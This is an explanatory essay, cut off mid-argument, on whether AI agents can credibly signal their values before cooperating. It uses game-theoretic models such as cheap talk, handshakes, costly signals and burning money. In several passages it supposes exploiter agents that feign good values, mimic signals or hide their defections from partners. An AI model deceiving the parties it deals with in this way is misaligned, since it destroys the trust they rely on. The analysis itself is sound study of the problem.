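# Whether AI agents can credibly signal their values to one another before cooperating

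## What one agent needs to know about another before it cooperates

Credible signalling is a topic in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other parties decide. One party's words or acts are a credible signal when they give another party good reason to change its mind about something it cannot observe directly. The question of credibility arises between AI agents (software systems that pursue goals and choose actions with some independence) whenever two of them could gain by working together and neither knows the other's goals. Each could declare its values, but an agent that plans to exploit its partner has a strong reason to declare good ones, so the partner has to decide how far to believe the declaration, if at all.

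Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have studied versions of this problem involving job applicants and hostile states. Most of their tools also apply to AI agents, and a very small game is enough to introduce them.

### A game with two kinds of player

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The numbers measure how much a player values each outcome overall, including any concern it has for the other player.

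Defecting gives a player more whatever the partner does, 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried a game of this form on two colleagues in 1950, for a hundred rounds in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). They doubted that real players would settle on the equilibrium the theory predicted.

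So far each player knows what the other wants. When players lack this knowledge, game theorists assign each player a type, which Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, defines as a variable that summarises a player's private information. Here the private information is the agent's values, and there are two types. An exploiter has the payoffs just given. A reciprocator has the same payoffs, except that it values taking advantage of a cooperating partner at 2 instead of 5.

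| Outcome | Exploiter's payoff | Reciprocator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| It defects, its partner cooperates | 5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| It cooperates, its partner defects | 0 | 0 |

Because of that one number, a reciprocator does best to cooperate with a cooperator (3 against 2) and to defect against a defector (1 against 0). Two reciprocators who know each other's values are therefore in a stag hunt. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau, which Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, turns into a game: two hunters can catch a deer only together, and either can leave to catch a hare alone. Hunting the deer together is an equilibrium, and so is hunting hares separately. In the simplest version, a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. Skyrms also allows a variant in which hunting hares is worth a little more when the other hunter is after the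 deer, because there is no competition for hares. The reciprocator's payoffs fit that variant, since defecting is worth 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, what is rational for each player conflicts with what is good for both. These need not conflict in the stag hunt, where a rational player's choice depends on what it expects of its partner. To reach the better outcome, Skyrms writes, the players "need a measure of trust".

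Political scientists have used a player much like the reciprocator for decades. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, set out a theory of how wary states could reassure each other. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model on human subjects in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. They describe it as a game in which each player may have stag-hunt or Prisoner's Dilemma preferences and knows only its own. Their benign player's payoffs are each 1 less than the reciprocator's. They follow Kydd in using "trust" to mean the probability a player assigns to its partner being benign.

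### How much trust is enough

A reciprocator estimates that its partner will cooperate with probability *q*. If the reciprocator cooperates, it gets 3 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3*q*. If it defects, it gets 2 with probability *q* and 1 otherwise, for an average of 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = *q* + 1. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3*q* ≥ *q* + 1, or *q* ≥ 1/2.

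The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Skyrms's own example, a shared deer is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 and hunting deer alone is worth nothing, so a hunter needs to be at least 75% sure that its companion will hunt deer before doing the same.

Suppose that 40% of the agents in a population are reciprocators, that pairs form at random, and that everybody knows the figure. Exploiters always defect, so even if every reciprocator cooperated, a random partner would cooperate with probability 0.4. A reciprocator could then expect 1.2 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it defects. The other reciprocators defect for the same reason, and everybody gets 1.

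In such a population, 16 of every 100 pairs consist of two reciprocators. If they could recognise each other, each could get 3, because each would willingly cooperate with a partner it knew to be a reciprocator and expected to cooperate in turn. They lose two thirds of that payoff because neither can tell what kind of agent it is facing.

Raising the share of reciprocators to 60% makes cooperation among them an equilibrium (1.8 against 1.6), but general defection remains one too. *Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap* (Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli, 2021) reports a laboratory game with the same structure. Half the players on average were of the cooperative type, and that type needed only about a 28% chance of cooperation to make cooperating worthwhile. Cooperative players who could not communicate chose to cooperate 55.5% of the time. They earned 21.7 on average, compared with 20 under universal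 defection and 30 in the best equilibrium, so they captured less than a fifth of the available gain.

### When a signal deserves belief

The obvious remedy is for agents to send each other some sign of their type before they choose. How far a sign should change a partner's mind depends on Bayesian updating, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose 40 of 100 agents are reciprocators, and all 40 send a certain message, as do 20 of the 60 exploiters. Of the 60 agents that send it, 40 are reciprocators, so a recipient should raise its estimate that the sender is a reciprocator from 40% to 67%. That is above the threshold, provided that reciprocators who have exchanged the message then cooperate. If 40 exploiters send it, the estimate is exactly 50%. If all 60 do, it stays at 40%.

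In what game theorists call a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals, so the receiver learns the sender's type, and no type would gain by switching to another's signal. At the other extreme is a pooling equilibrium, in which all types send the same signal and the receiver learns nothing from it. Sobel points out that there are also intermediate cases, in which a signal changes the odds that the sender is a given type but leaves some uncertainty. In the running example, a message that reciprocators are one and a half times as likely to send as exploiters would be just enough to justify cooperating.

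A signal is credible if it should change the belief of a rational receiver who considers every type's incentive to send it. If its partner believes the signal and cooperates, an exploiter's payoff rises from 1 to 5 and a reciprocator's from 1 to 3, so the exploiter has the stronger motive to send whatever message reciprocators send. A receiver who knows that only 20 of 60 exploiters currently send that message should therefore ask what is stopping the other 40.

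A statement can be true and sincere and still not be credible. Fearon (1995) gives an example in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it had little effect in Berlin because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to issue it whether or not Russia meant to fight. The German secretary of state had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

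The definition concerns what a receiver should believe, which may differ from what it does believe. Yoder and Haynes call a signal objectively credible if benign types are more likely than hostile ones to send it. They define subjective credibility as how much receivers actually change their minds. Their human subjects learned less from good signals than the theory predicts. Whether AI agents learn too little or too much from such signals is an empirical question.

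### Values, intentions and commitments

Before cooperating, an agent might describe its values to a prospective partner, by saying that it would rather cooperate than exploit, or announce an intention, by saying that it is going to cooperate. It might also bind itself, with a contract, a forfeitable deposit or a change to its own program, so that it will cooperate whatever it later prefers. A commitment device is anything that binds an agent in advance to an action or to a rule for choosing actions. The differences between these declarations matter a good deal between strangers. They matter less between friends, because a friend who means well usually follows through.

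An agent's values do not fully determine its actions. Two reciprocators that are certain of each other's values still face two equilibria, one where both cooperate and get 3 each, and one where both defect and get 1 each. If either suspects that its partner is nervous about cooperating, it has reason to defect itself. Skyrms borrows an example from Hume in which two men sit in a boat with an oar each. Both want to get across, but rowing is pointless for either man unless the other rows too.

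An agent's actions don't conclusively reveal its values either. Yoder and Haynes study a two-round game with higher stakes in the second round. When trust starts high and the first-round stakes are low, there is an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates in the first round, including hostile players, who then defect in the second. An observer therefore can't learn from the first round which players are hostile.

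Sobel treats announcing an intention separately from describing values, because an announcement can matter even when no one has private information. It can help players settle on one of several equilibria, which the two reciprocators need to do once they have recognised each other. An announcement doesn't help an agent whose partner knows it is an exploiter, because an exploiter gains by defecting whatever it has announced.

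A commitment device that forces an exploiter to cooperate makes it a safe partner for as long as the device works, even though its values are no better. A reciprocator with excellent values but no commitment may still defect because it fears being exploited. However, an exploiter would lie about having made a commitment, so its partner needs evidence of the commitment just as it would need evidence of the values.

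### Two causes of costly conflict

Fearon asks why rational leaders go to war. Fighting harms both sides, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both would prefer. He finds essentially two good explanations for why they fail to reach one. States have private information about their strength and their willingness to fight, and incentives to misrepresent it. States may also be unable to commit to a bargain, because one of them would have reason to break it later.

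In *When would AGIs engage in conflict*, part of a series with Martin and DiGiovanni, Clifton applies this analysis to artificial general intelligences, hypothetical AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level. Clifton calls a conflict costly if there is another outcome that all the agents involved would prefer. Mutual defection in the running example is therefore a costly conflict for every pair, since both types prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1.

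However, pairs fail to cooperate for different reasons. If all agents could see each other's values, the 16 pairs of reciprocators in every 100 could cooperate. The other 84 pairs contain at least one exploiter, which would still defect, and its partner would expect this and defect too. Both agents would then get 1, and they could cooperate only if they had some means of commitment.

In this game, commitment is nearly all that matters. A device that bound both agents to cooperate would suit every possible pair, so neither agent would need to know the other's type. But the game has only one possible bargain, and everybody is known to want it. Most bargaining is also about terms, and which terms an agent will accept depends on its values. In Fearon's model, one state decides how much to seize from another, which then gives way or fights. If the first state cannot learn how much a war would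 harm the second, it does not know how much the second would tolerate losing. Unless the first state fears war too much itself, its best choice then usually carries some risk of war, because it gains more from seizing more if the other side gives way.

Clifton sees grounds for hope about both openness and commitment. Advanced AI systems might let their counterparts inspect copies of them, or might jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton also gives reasons for doubt. An agent that takes the time to design a more transparent successor may fall behind its rivals. The ability to start a destructive conflict may arrive before the ability to examine another system's workings. And a very complex agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that no one can easily check it. Clifton adds that neither openness nor commitment removes another cause of conflict,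 miscoordination. Two agents, each unsure what the other will insist on, may bind themselves to incompatible demands. All of this reasoning is about systems that might exist. It shows that the two remedies are possible in principle, but not how likely anyone is to get them working in time.

### Five views of what could make a declaration believable

One view is that an agent can credibly convey its values in plain words, even when speaking requires no sacrifice and creates no commitment, as long as its interests overlap enough with the listener's. A stricter view is that a signal deserves belief only when an exploiter would lose too much by copying it. Others hope to let a partner observe an agent's values directly, so that it need not rely on what the agent chooses to tell it. A more radical proposal is to let agents read each other's code and make their cooperation depend on what they find,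 which might make statements of values unnecessary. The remaining view is that agents should prove their private values to each other only under an agreement that limits how the other side may use the knowledge.

The disagreement between these views depends partly on facts about AI. These include whether an agent has anything to lose if its owners can copy, retrain or delete it, whether it can prove which program it is running, let alone what its values are, and how current language models behave when they make or receive such declarations. A prior question is whether more credibility would be good at all, since an agent that could make its promises believable could presumably do the same for its threats.

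## The case that words alone can carry information

Cheap talk can carry information even though it consists of messages that have no direct effect on anyone's payoff, bind nobody and can't be checked by the listener. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call the opposite view a verbal confusion. Such a message can have a large indirect effect on payoffs by changing what the listener does. A misinformed listener makes mistakes, and a speaker who would suffer from those mistakes has a reason to tell the truth.

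In their main example, a company called Rayco has a hard job and an easy one, and wants to give an applicant, Sally, the job that fits her ability. Only Sally knows how able she is. If an able Sally would find the easy job boring and a less able Sally would find the hard one miserable, she can tell Rayco her ability and Rayco can believe her. But if the hard job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability, a less able Sally would also claim to be able. Rayco knows this, so it learns nothing from the claim.

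AI agents that divide up work may or may not have a reason to mislead each other about their values. If one kind of agent cares most about speed and another about accuracy, and each wants the task that suits its values, each can just say which kind it is. Such statements become less reliable when an agent wants its partner to be wrong about its values.

### When interests partly overlap

Most relationships lie somewhere between these two cases. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the model that economists still use for them. A sender learns its type, a number θ between 0 and 1, and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action *a*, also between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to equal θ, while the sender wants it to equal θ + *b*, where *b* is a fixed bias that both know. In the easiest version to calculate, every type is equally likely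 and each player loses the square of the distance between the action and its own ideal, so the receiver's payoff is −(*a* − θ)² and the sender's is −(*a* − θ − *b*)².

The action might be the share of a common computing budget that one agent gives another, and the type might be the share that the second agent's work warrants. With *b* = 1/20, the second agent always wants five percentage points more than a fully informed partner would give it.

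Complete honesty is impossible here. If the receiver believed exact claims, a sender of type 0.40 would claim 0.45. If the receiver subtracted 0.05 from every claim, the sender would add 0.10, and so on. But as Farrell and Rabin point out, this reasoning assumes that a meaningful message must be precise. If the receiver responds in only a few ways, even the smallest available exaggeration may be too large to benefit the sender.

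Suppose the sender's messages can lead to only two actions, 0.2 and 0.7. The sender picks the message whose action is nearer its ideal. The midpoint between the actions is 0.45, so with a bias of 0.05, types below 0.40 prefer the lower action and types above it prefer the higher one. A receiver who hears the low message therefore knows that the type lies between 0 and 0.40, and its best response is the middle of that interval, 0.2. After the high message, its best response is the middle of the remaining interval, 0.7. Neither player wants to change its strategy, so this is an equilibrium in which the receiver learns something true about the sender's type from the message.

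The same logic applies to any number of actions. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, part of the notes for an MIT course, proves that every equilibrium of the model divides the range of types into a limited number of unbroken intervals, with the message revealing only which interval the type is in. At each cut point between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between the two neighbouring actions, which means that its ideal lies exactly halfway between them. If three successive cut points are θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂, the actions are (θ₀ + θ₁)/2 and (θ₁ + θ₂)/2, and setting their average equal to θ₁ + *b* gives

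θ₂ − θ₁ = (θ₁ − θ₀) + 4*b*.

So each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it, or 1/5 longer when *b* = 1/20. Three intervals of lengths *x*, *x* + 1/5 and *x* + 2/5 must add up to 1, so *x* = 2/15, and the cut points are 2/15 and 7/15. The receiver responds to the three messages with 1/15, 3/10 and 11/15. Four intervals won't fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 6/5.

The intervals get longer towards the top because the sender is tempted to exaggerate. A partner can infer how much an agent needs quite precisely when the agent says it needs little, but only roughly when it says it needs a lot.

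A larger bias allows fewer intervals. The last column of the table compares the receiver's average squared error with what that error would be if the receiver heard nothing.

| Bias *b* | Most intervals possible | Cut points | Reduction in receiver's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3 | 2/15 and 7/15 | 81% |
| 1/10 | 2 | 3/10 | 63% |
| 1/5 | 2 | 1/10 | 27% |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

At a bias of 1/100, seven intervals are possible, and they reduce the receiver's average loss by 96%. The sender benefits too, because its average loss is the receiver's plus *b*². A biased sender would therefore want its partner to understand it better on average, even though it would exaggerate in any particular case if its partner would believe it.

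### Why a listener might ignore honest words

No matter how small the bias is, the game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's messages have nothing to do with its type and the receiver ignores them. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, because the receiver ignores whatever the sender says and the messages contain nothing the receiver could use. Crawford (1998) explains in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that game theorists' usual methods of discarding implausible equilibria fail here because they distinguish messages by their effects on payoffs, and cheap-talk messages have no direct effect on payoffs.

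Farrell and Rabin think babbling, where listeners treat messages as meaningless, is absurd between players who share a language and have no reason to lie. Listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. AI agents trained on human text presumably start with a shared language too.

A test by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which Wolitzky describes, also gives a more formal reason to expect the informative equilibria. An equilibrium fails the test if a sender of the lowest type would gain by revealing itself. With a bias of 1/20, a sender of type 0 wants an action of 1/20. Under babbling the receiver always chooses 1/2, so this sender would rather reveal its type and get 0. In the two-interval equilibrium it gets 1/5 and would still rather reveal its type. In the three-interval equilibrium it gets 1/15, which it prefers to 0, so only this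 equilibrium passes. Chen, Kartik and Sobel show that the test holds if lying has even a tiny cost, or if there is a small chance that the sender is honest and the receiver credulous. Their proof also assumes that higher types never send lower messages.

Still, agents may not reveal everything they credibly could. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells Rayco, it hires her to do that task, which is worth 2 to her. If she keeps quiet, it hires her as a manager, which is worth 3. In theory there is an equilibrium in which she tells, but it requires Rayco to interpret "I won't tell you" as naming one of the tasks. An agent with respectable values may likewise keep them to itself because a partner who knew them would offer worse terms.

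### Algorithms that learn to talk

The theory describes players who have already reached an equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, examined whether very simple learning programs reach one by themselves. Their version of the game has six types, six messages and eleven actions. The sender keeps a table of the estimated payoff from each message for each type, and the receiver keeps a similar table for each action after each message. Both programs mostly choose the option with the highest estimate, occasionally try another, and update the relevant entry after every round. They gradually stop experimenting. They begin with no language and remember earlier rounds only through their tables.

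Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias from 0 to 0.5. The programs typically settled in fewer than a million rounds, most of them in a Nash equilibrium or very near one. The sender's messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. Babbling is the only equilibrium when the bias is above 0.3. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the programs reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative one.

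The programs fell further short of the most informative outcome when the bias was small. Neighbouring types in this version are 0.2 apart, so a sender with a bias below 0.1 would end up further from its ideal by claiming to be the next type up than by telling the truth. Complete honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but the programs were completely honest only when the bias was almost zero. At a bias of about 0.05, they had already dropped to the equilibrium that is the best available when the bias is just above 0.1. Letting them experiment for longer brought them closer to the most informative outcome.

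When low types were more common than high ones, the receiver did worse than if it had ignored the sender, and the sender did better. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this result, though they suspect it arises because the receiver sometimes has several equally good actions.

These programs are far simpler than the language models that now exchange messages, and they had hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn what each signal meant. Still, the simulations show that talk can be informative without moral scruples or sophisticated reasoning. A partial overlap of interests was enough for programs that pursued only reward.

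### Announcing an intention to cooperate

Two reciprocators that know each other's values still have to settle on cooperating. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a statement about what the speaker will do. The statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If two people want to eat together and one says which restaurant she is going to, her statement passes both tests. A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails both.

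A reciprocator that says "I will cooperate" passes the first test, because if its partner believes it and cooperates, it gets 3 by keeping its word and 2 by breaking it. It fails the second test, because a reciprocator that means to defect also wants to be believed. It gets 2 if its partner cooperates and only 1 if its partner defects. The partner therefore learns only that the speaker wants it to cooperate, which it already knew. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection in 1990, using a stag hunt of the same form. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes his conclusion that an agreement to play the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do".

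The natural reply is that a reciprocator would plan to defect only if it expected its partner to defect. If it thinks its announcement has at least an even chance of bringing about cooperation, it does best to cooperate, so a sender that expects to be believed has a reason to do what it announced. Farrell suggested in 1988 that Aumann's argument is compelling if the speaker chooses its action before its words, but much less so if it speaks first and decides afterwards. However, a sender that expects not to be believed has just as good a reason to defect. As Charness notes, both views are internally consistent, and which is right depends on what people believe.

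Experiments with human players have produced mixed results. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had 160 people in Manchester play one of two stag hunts. In one, the safe choice paid the same whatever the partner did, so players who chose it had no reason to mislead their partner. The other had the feature Aumann objects to. Charness had students in Barcelona play three games like Aumann's. The table shows the percentage of pairs that reached the better equilibrium.

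| Experiment | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, safe choice pays a fixed amount | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, Aumann's kind of game | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, three games of Aumann's kind | 13% to 21% | 84% to 88% |

In the Manchester experiment, players announced the cooperative choice about equally often in both games. Those announcements were true 87% of the time in the first game but only 45% in the second, which strongly supports Aumann. In Charness's results, 282 of 315 announcements of the cooperative choice led both players to cooperate, which looks like an equally strong refutation of Aumann.

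In Charness's experiment, one player in each pair sent a written note, while in Manchester both players made announcements by computer. Having two senders is unlikely to have hurt cooperation in Manchester, since in an earlier stag-hunt experiment that Crawford surveys, 90% of pairs reached the better equilibrium with two-way messages and 53% with one-way messages. The difference in payoffs may matter more. In the second Manchester game, a player that meant to defect gained 200 points if its partner cooperated, while a player that expected its partner to cooperate gained only 100 by cooperating too. In Charness's games those two gains were equal, as they are in the running example, at 1 each. If this difference explains the results, it would favour the reciprocators in the running example, but neither experiment isolates its effect.

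Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing by having senders choose their action before writing the message. Behaviour became erratic and much closer to behaviour without messages, so the order seems to matter.

The Barcelona students probably kept their word in the stag hunt because they gained by keeping it. Farrell and Rabin remark that people lie less than game theory suggests they should, but a dislike of lying probably doesn't explain the result on its own. When Charness ran a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same kind of written note, senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 cases and kept the promise only about a tenth of the time. Both players cooperated after just one of those 71 promises. An AI agent with no scruples about lying would have the same incentive to keep its word in a stag hunt.

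### Declaring values to a stranger

In the running example, the declaration that matters between strangers is "I am a reciprocator". The self-committing test does not apply, because the declaration describes what the agent already is. The declaration fails the self-signalling test badly, because an exploiter that makes it gains 4 if its partner believes it and cooperates.

An exploiter whose partner cooperates with probability *p* gets 1 + 4*p* on average, so it will send whichever message makes cooperation most likely. If some message could persuade a reciprocator to cooperate, every exploiter would send it. With 40% reciprocators, the recipient's estimate of the chance that the sender is a reciprocator would then stay too low to justify cooperating. No such message can therefore exist in equilibrium, and everybody gets 1, as they would without communication. As with the less able Sally,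 the obstacle is that every type wants the same response. Wolitzky gives this as a standard case in which all equilibria are uninformative.

If 60% of agents are reciprocators, cooperation among them is already an equilibrium, and exchanging announcements could help them reach it instead of general defection. The announcements still don't reveal an agent's type, because everyone makes the same one. They can't create trust in this game, so they can help only if there is enough of it to begin with.

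Even an agent that always wants its partner to cooperate can be credible on other subjects. Wolitzky takes an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh of a seller who wants to sell one of two goods but does not care which. The buyer's value for each good, and for buying nothing, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the seller says which good is better, the buyer expects a value of 2/3 from it and buys with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 if the seller says nothing. An exploiter might likewise be honest about which of two joint projects its partner would prefer. Wolitzky questions how robust the example is, because even a slight preference for one good could determine what the seller says.

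### The secret handshake

The economist Arthur Robson reached a more hopeful result in 1990, in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, by dropping the assumption that players reason about each other. In evolutionary models, agents follow fixed rules, and rules that earn more become more common. Suppose everyone in a population defects and earns 1. Then a few newcomers appear that send a signal nobody else uses, cooperate with anyone who sends it, and defect against everyone else. Robson called the signal a secret handshake. Sending it doesn't lower the newcomers' payoff, and they risk nothing by using it, because they defect against the incumbents just as the incumbents defect against them.

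If newcomers make up 10% of the population and pairs form at random, a newcomer gets 1 in 90% of encounters and 3 in the other 10%, for an average of 1.2. The incumbents still get 1, so the newcomers spread.

What happens next depends on the game. Eventually a mimic may appear that sends the signal and then defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a rare mimic gets 5 from each newcomer it meets and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1.4. Mimics spread faster than the newcomers, who get 0 whenever they meet one, and the population returns to general defection. Another unused signal, if one exists, could start the process again. With the reciprocator's stag-hunt payoffs, the mimic gets only 2 from each newcomer, for an average of 1.1. The newcomers average 1.2, so mimics die out and cooperation takes over. A costless signal can therefore establish cooperation permanently in a stag hunt, but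 only temporarily in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The mixed population in the running example already contains potential mimics, since any exploiter that learns the handshake gains by using it. Until an exploiter learns it, the reciprocators could cooperate. But they would all have to know the handshake for it to work between strangers, and the more widely they use it, the easier it is for an exploiter to learn.

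## The case that only costly signals are believed

One view holds that a sign of good values deserves belief only if an agent with bad values would be worse off for displaying it. A secret handshake stops working once exploiters learn it, because they lose nothing by copying it. Economists and biologists developed this idea separately in the 1970s, economists to explain how employers judge job applicants and biologists to explain the peacock's tail.

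### Education as a signal

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell when hiring how productive an applicant is. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Any of them can get an education, which in this example does not make them more productive. Counting money, time and effort, a level of education *y* costs a less productive applicant *y* and a more productive one *y*/2.

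Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with an education of at least *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. Applicants then have reason to choose only 0 or *y*\*. A less productive applicant chooses 0 if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, so *y*\* must be more than 1. A more productive applicant chooses *y*\* if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, so *y*\* must be less than 2. For any *y*\* between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get the education, and the employer's later experience confirms the belief behind the pay scale.

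If education were equally burdensome for everyone, it could carry no information in equilibrium, because all applicants would face the same choice. Spence therefore needed a condition that economists now call single crossing. On a graph of pay against education, each applicant has a curve joining combinations that the applicant finds equally good. A less productive applicant needs a larger rise in pay to accept more education, so that applicant's curve is steeper and can cross a more productive applicant's curve only once. Beyond the crossing point, some combinations attract the more productive applicant and put off the less productive one.

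### Handicaps in biology

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that elaborate ornaments such as the peacock's tail exist because they are a burden. Zahavi thought that the harm to a male's survival demonstrated his genetic quality to females (Penn and Számadó, 2019, *The Handicap Principle*). He later stated that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly" (quoted in Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025, *A general signalling theory*).

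The idea became widely accepted after Grafen's *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990) put it into mathematics. In Grafen's model a male's fitness is *w*(*a*, *p*, *q*), where *q* is his true quality, *a* is how much he advertises and *p* is the quality that females infer. The effect on his fitness of a little more advertising is *w*₁, which is negative, and the effect of a slightly better assessment is *w*₂, which is positive. An honest equilibrium exists if *w*₁/*w*₂ rises with *q*, so that better males lose less fitness through advertising for each unit they gain from a better assessment. Grafen also proves a converse, that if advertising rises with quality in a stable equilibrium and males benefit from a better assessment, then advertising must reduce fitness, and reduce it relatively more for worse males.

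The same mathematics applies to an antelope that leaps high while fleeing a lion. Leaping slows any antelope down, but it is more dangerous for a weak one, so the lion could take a high leap as a sign of strength and chase something else. Grafen offers this as a coherent possibility that zoologists would have to check.

Grafen's result holds if two simpler conditions are both met. Extra advertising must cost worse males more, and better males must gain at least as much as worse ones from a better assessment. Exploiters break the second condition because they gain more from a better assessment than better types do.

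### Why exploiters are harder to screen out

Suppose an agent faces a known reciprocator, which will cooperate only if convinced that the agent is a reciprocator too. Convincing it raises the agent's payoff by 2 (from 1 to 3) if the agent is a reciprocator and by 4 (from 1 to 5) if the agent is an exploiter. So a signal separates the two types only if sending it lowers a reciprocator's payoff by at most 2 and an exploiter's by at least 4.

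A fee that is the same for both types cannot distinguish reciprocators from exploiters. If the fee is below 2, both types would pay it to convince the partner. If it is between 2 and 4, only exploiters would pay, so a partner that sees the payment should become more suspicious. Above 4, nobody would pay. The problem remains if agents must pay before they know whom they will meet. When 40% of partners are reciprocators, the average gain falls to 0.8 for a reciprocator and 1.6 for an exploiter, which is still twice as much.

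Spence's employer has an easier task because both kinds of applicant gain 1 by passing as productive, so any difference in cost allows a signal that separates them. In the running example, the signal must cost exploiters at least twice as much as it costs reciprocators. The table shows how much of the gain an honest signaller keeps with the least costly signal that separates the types.

| Cost to the worse type, as a multiple of the better type's cost | Gain that Spence's productive applicants keep | Gain that reciprocators keep |
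|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | no signal works |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

A costly signal of good values needs a cost that falls much more heavily on exploiters than on benevolent agents. Money is not an obvious candidate, because losing a given sum hurts a selfish agent about as much as it hurts a benevolent agent that has other uses for the money.

### What an equal fee can reveal

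An equal fee becomes informative when the agents will meet repeatedly and some care more about the future than others. An agent's discount factor is the value it places now on one unit of payoff in the next round. With a discount factor of 3/4, a payoff of 3 in every round is worth 3 + 3 × 3/4 + 3 × (3/4)² + …, or 12, and a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 4. A reciprocator with this discount factor would therefore pay up to 8 to replace lasting defection with lasting cooperation.

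Suppose a convinced partner cooperates until the other agent defects, then never cooperates again. An exploiter that cares only about the present round gains 4 from such a partner. A fee between 4 and 8 deters this exploiter, but the reciprocator is still willing to pay it.

But an exploiter may be patient too. If its discount factor is also 3/4, it can defect at once for a total of 5 + 3 = 8, or cooperate in every round for a total of 12. It therefore prefers to cooperate, gains as much as the reciprocator, and pays the same fee. A fee of 6, for example, is worth paying for every agent with a discount factor above 2/3, whichever type it is, and for no others, so paying it is evidence of patience but not of benevolence.

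The legal scholar Eric Posner built a theory of social norms on signals of this kind in *Law and Social Norms* (2000). He proposes that people follow norms largely to show that they value the future enough to be reliable partners. The examples he gave the University of Chicago Chronicle include how people dress, owning a nice car and giving to charity. In *Signaling Discount Rates* (2001), a review of the book, McAdams repeats Posner's example of a future payoff of 10 that is worth 9 today to a patient person and 7 to an impatient one. Only the patient person would spend 8 on a gift to start the relationship. McAdams stresses that the two are equally selfish.

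A patient, selfish partner is good enough for many purposes. In the running example, any exploiter with a discount factor above 1/2 prefers lasting cooperation to a single betrayal, provided that its partner would notice the betrayal. But if it could hide its defections, it would get 5 in every round. Perfect concealment would be worth 8 to an exploiter with a discount factor of 3/4. It would be worth nothing to one that cares only about the present round, which gets its 5 either way. McAdams concludes that where people can invest in hiding their cheating, patient people are the greater risk. So an agent that demonstrates great patience might be the wrong one to trust if it can hide its defections.

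Setting the right cost for a signal can also be hard. *Norms and Signals* (Mahoney, 2002) works through a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which only signals costing between $70 and $300 separate patient players from impatient ones. If impatient players can also alternate between cheating and being cheated, the minimum rises to about $80. The range depends on the payoffs, which vary between real encounters. Mahoney thinks such signals matter mainly in medium-sized communities. Family members already know each other's record, and strangers in a crowd are unlikely to meet again, so their patience is of little use to each other.

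Druzin, in *Law, Selfishness, and Signals*, objects that Posner leaves out people's sense of obligation to follow norms. A tourist may leave a tip, unseen, in a restaurant they never plan to visit again, even though tipping gains them no future partner. An agent that might face a hidden defector would want to detect this sense of obligation, but a fee that tests patience cannot show it.

### Burning money to show an intention

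Economists call openly destroying part of one's own payoff "burning money." It can work between two reciprocators that already know each other's values but are unsure whether the other will cooperate. It does so through forward induction, which means inferring what an agent plans to do from what it has already given up.

Suppose one of the reciprocators can destroy 0.5, 1 or 1.5 units of its payoff while the other watches. If it destroyed 1.5 and then defected, it would get at most 0.5, less than the 1 it could guarantee by defecting without destroying anything. A partner that sees it destroy 1.5 should therefore expect it to cooperate, and should cooperate too, which leaves the first agent with 1.5. Destroying 1 and then defecting would yield at most 1, less than that 1.5, so an agent that destroys 1 must also be planning to cooperate, and ends up with 2. By the same reasoning, it can secure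 2.5 by destroying 0.5. An agent that destroys nothing must be planning to cooperate as well, because defecting would give it at most 2, less than the 2.5 it could have secured.

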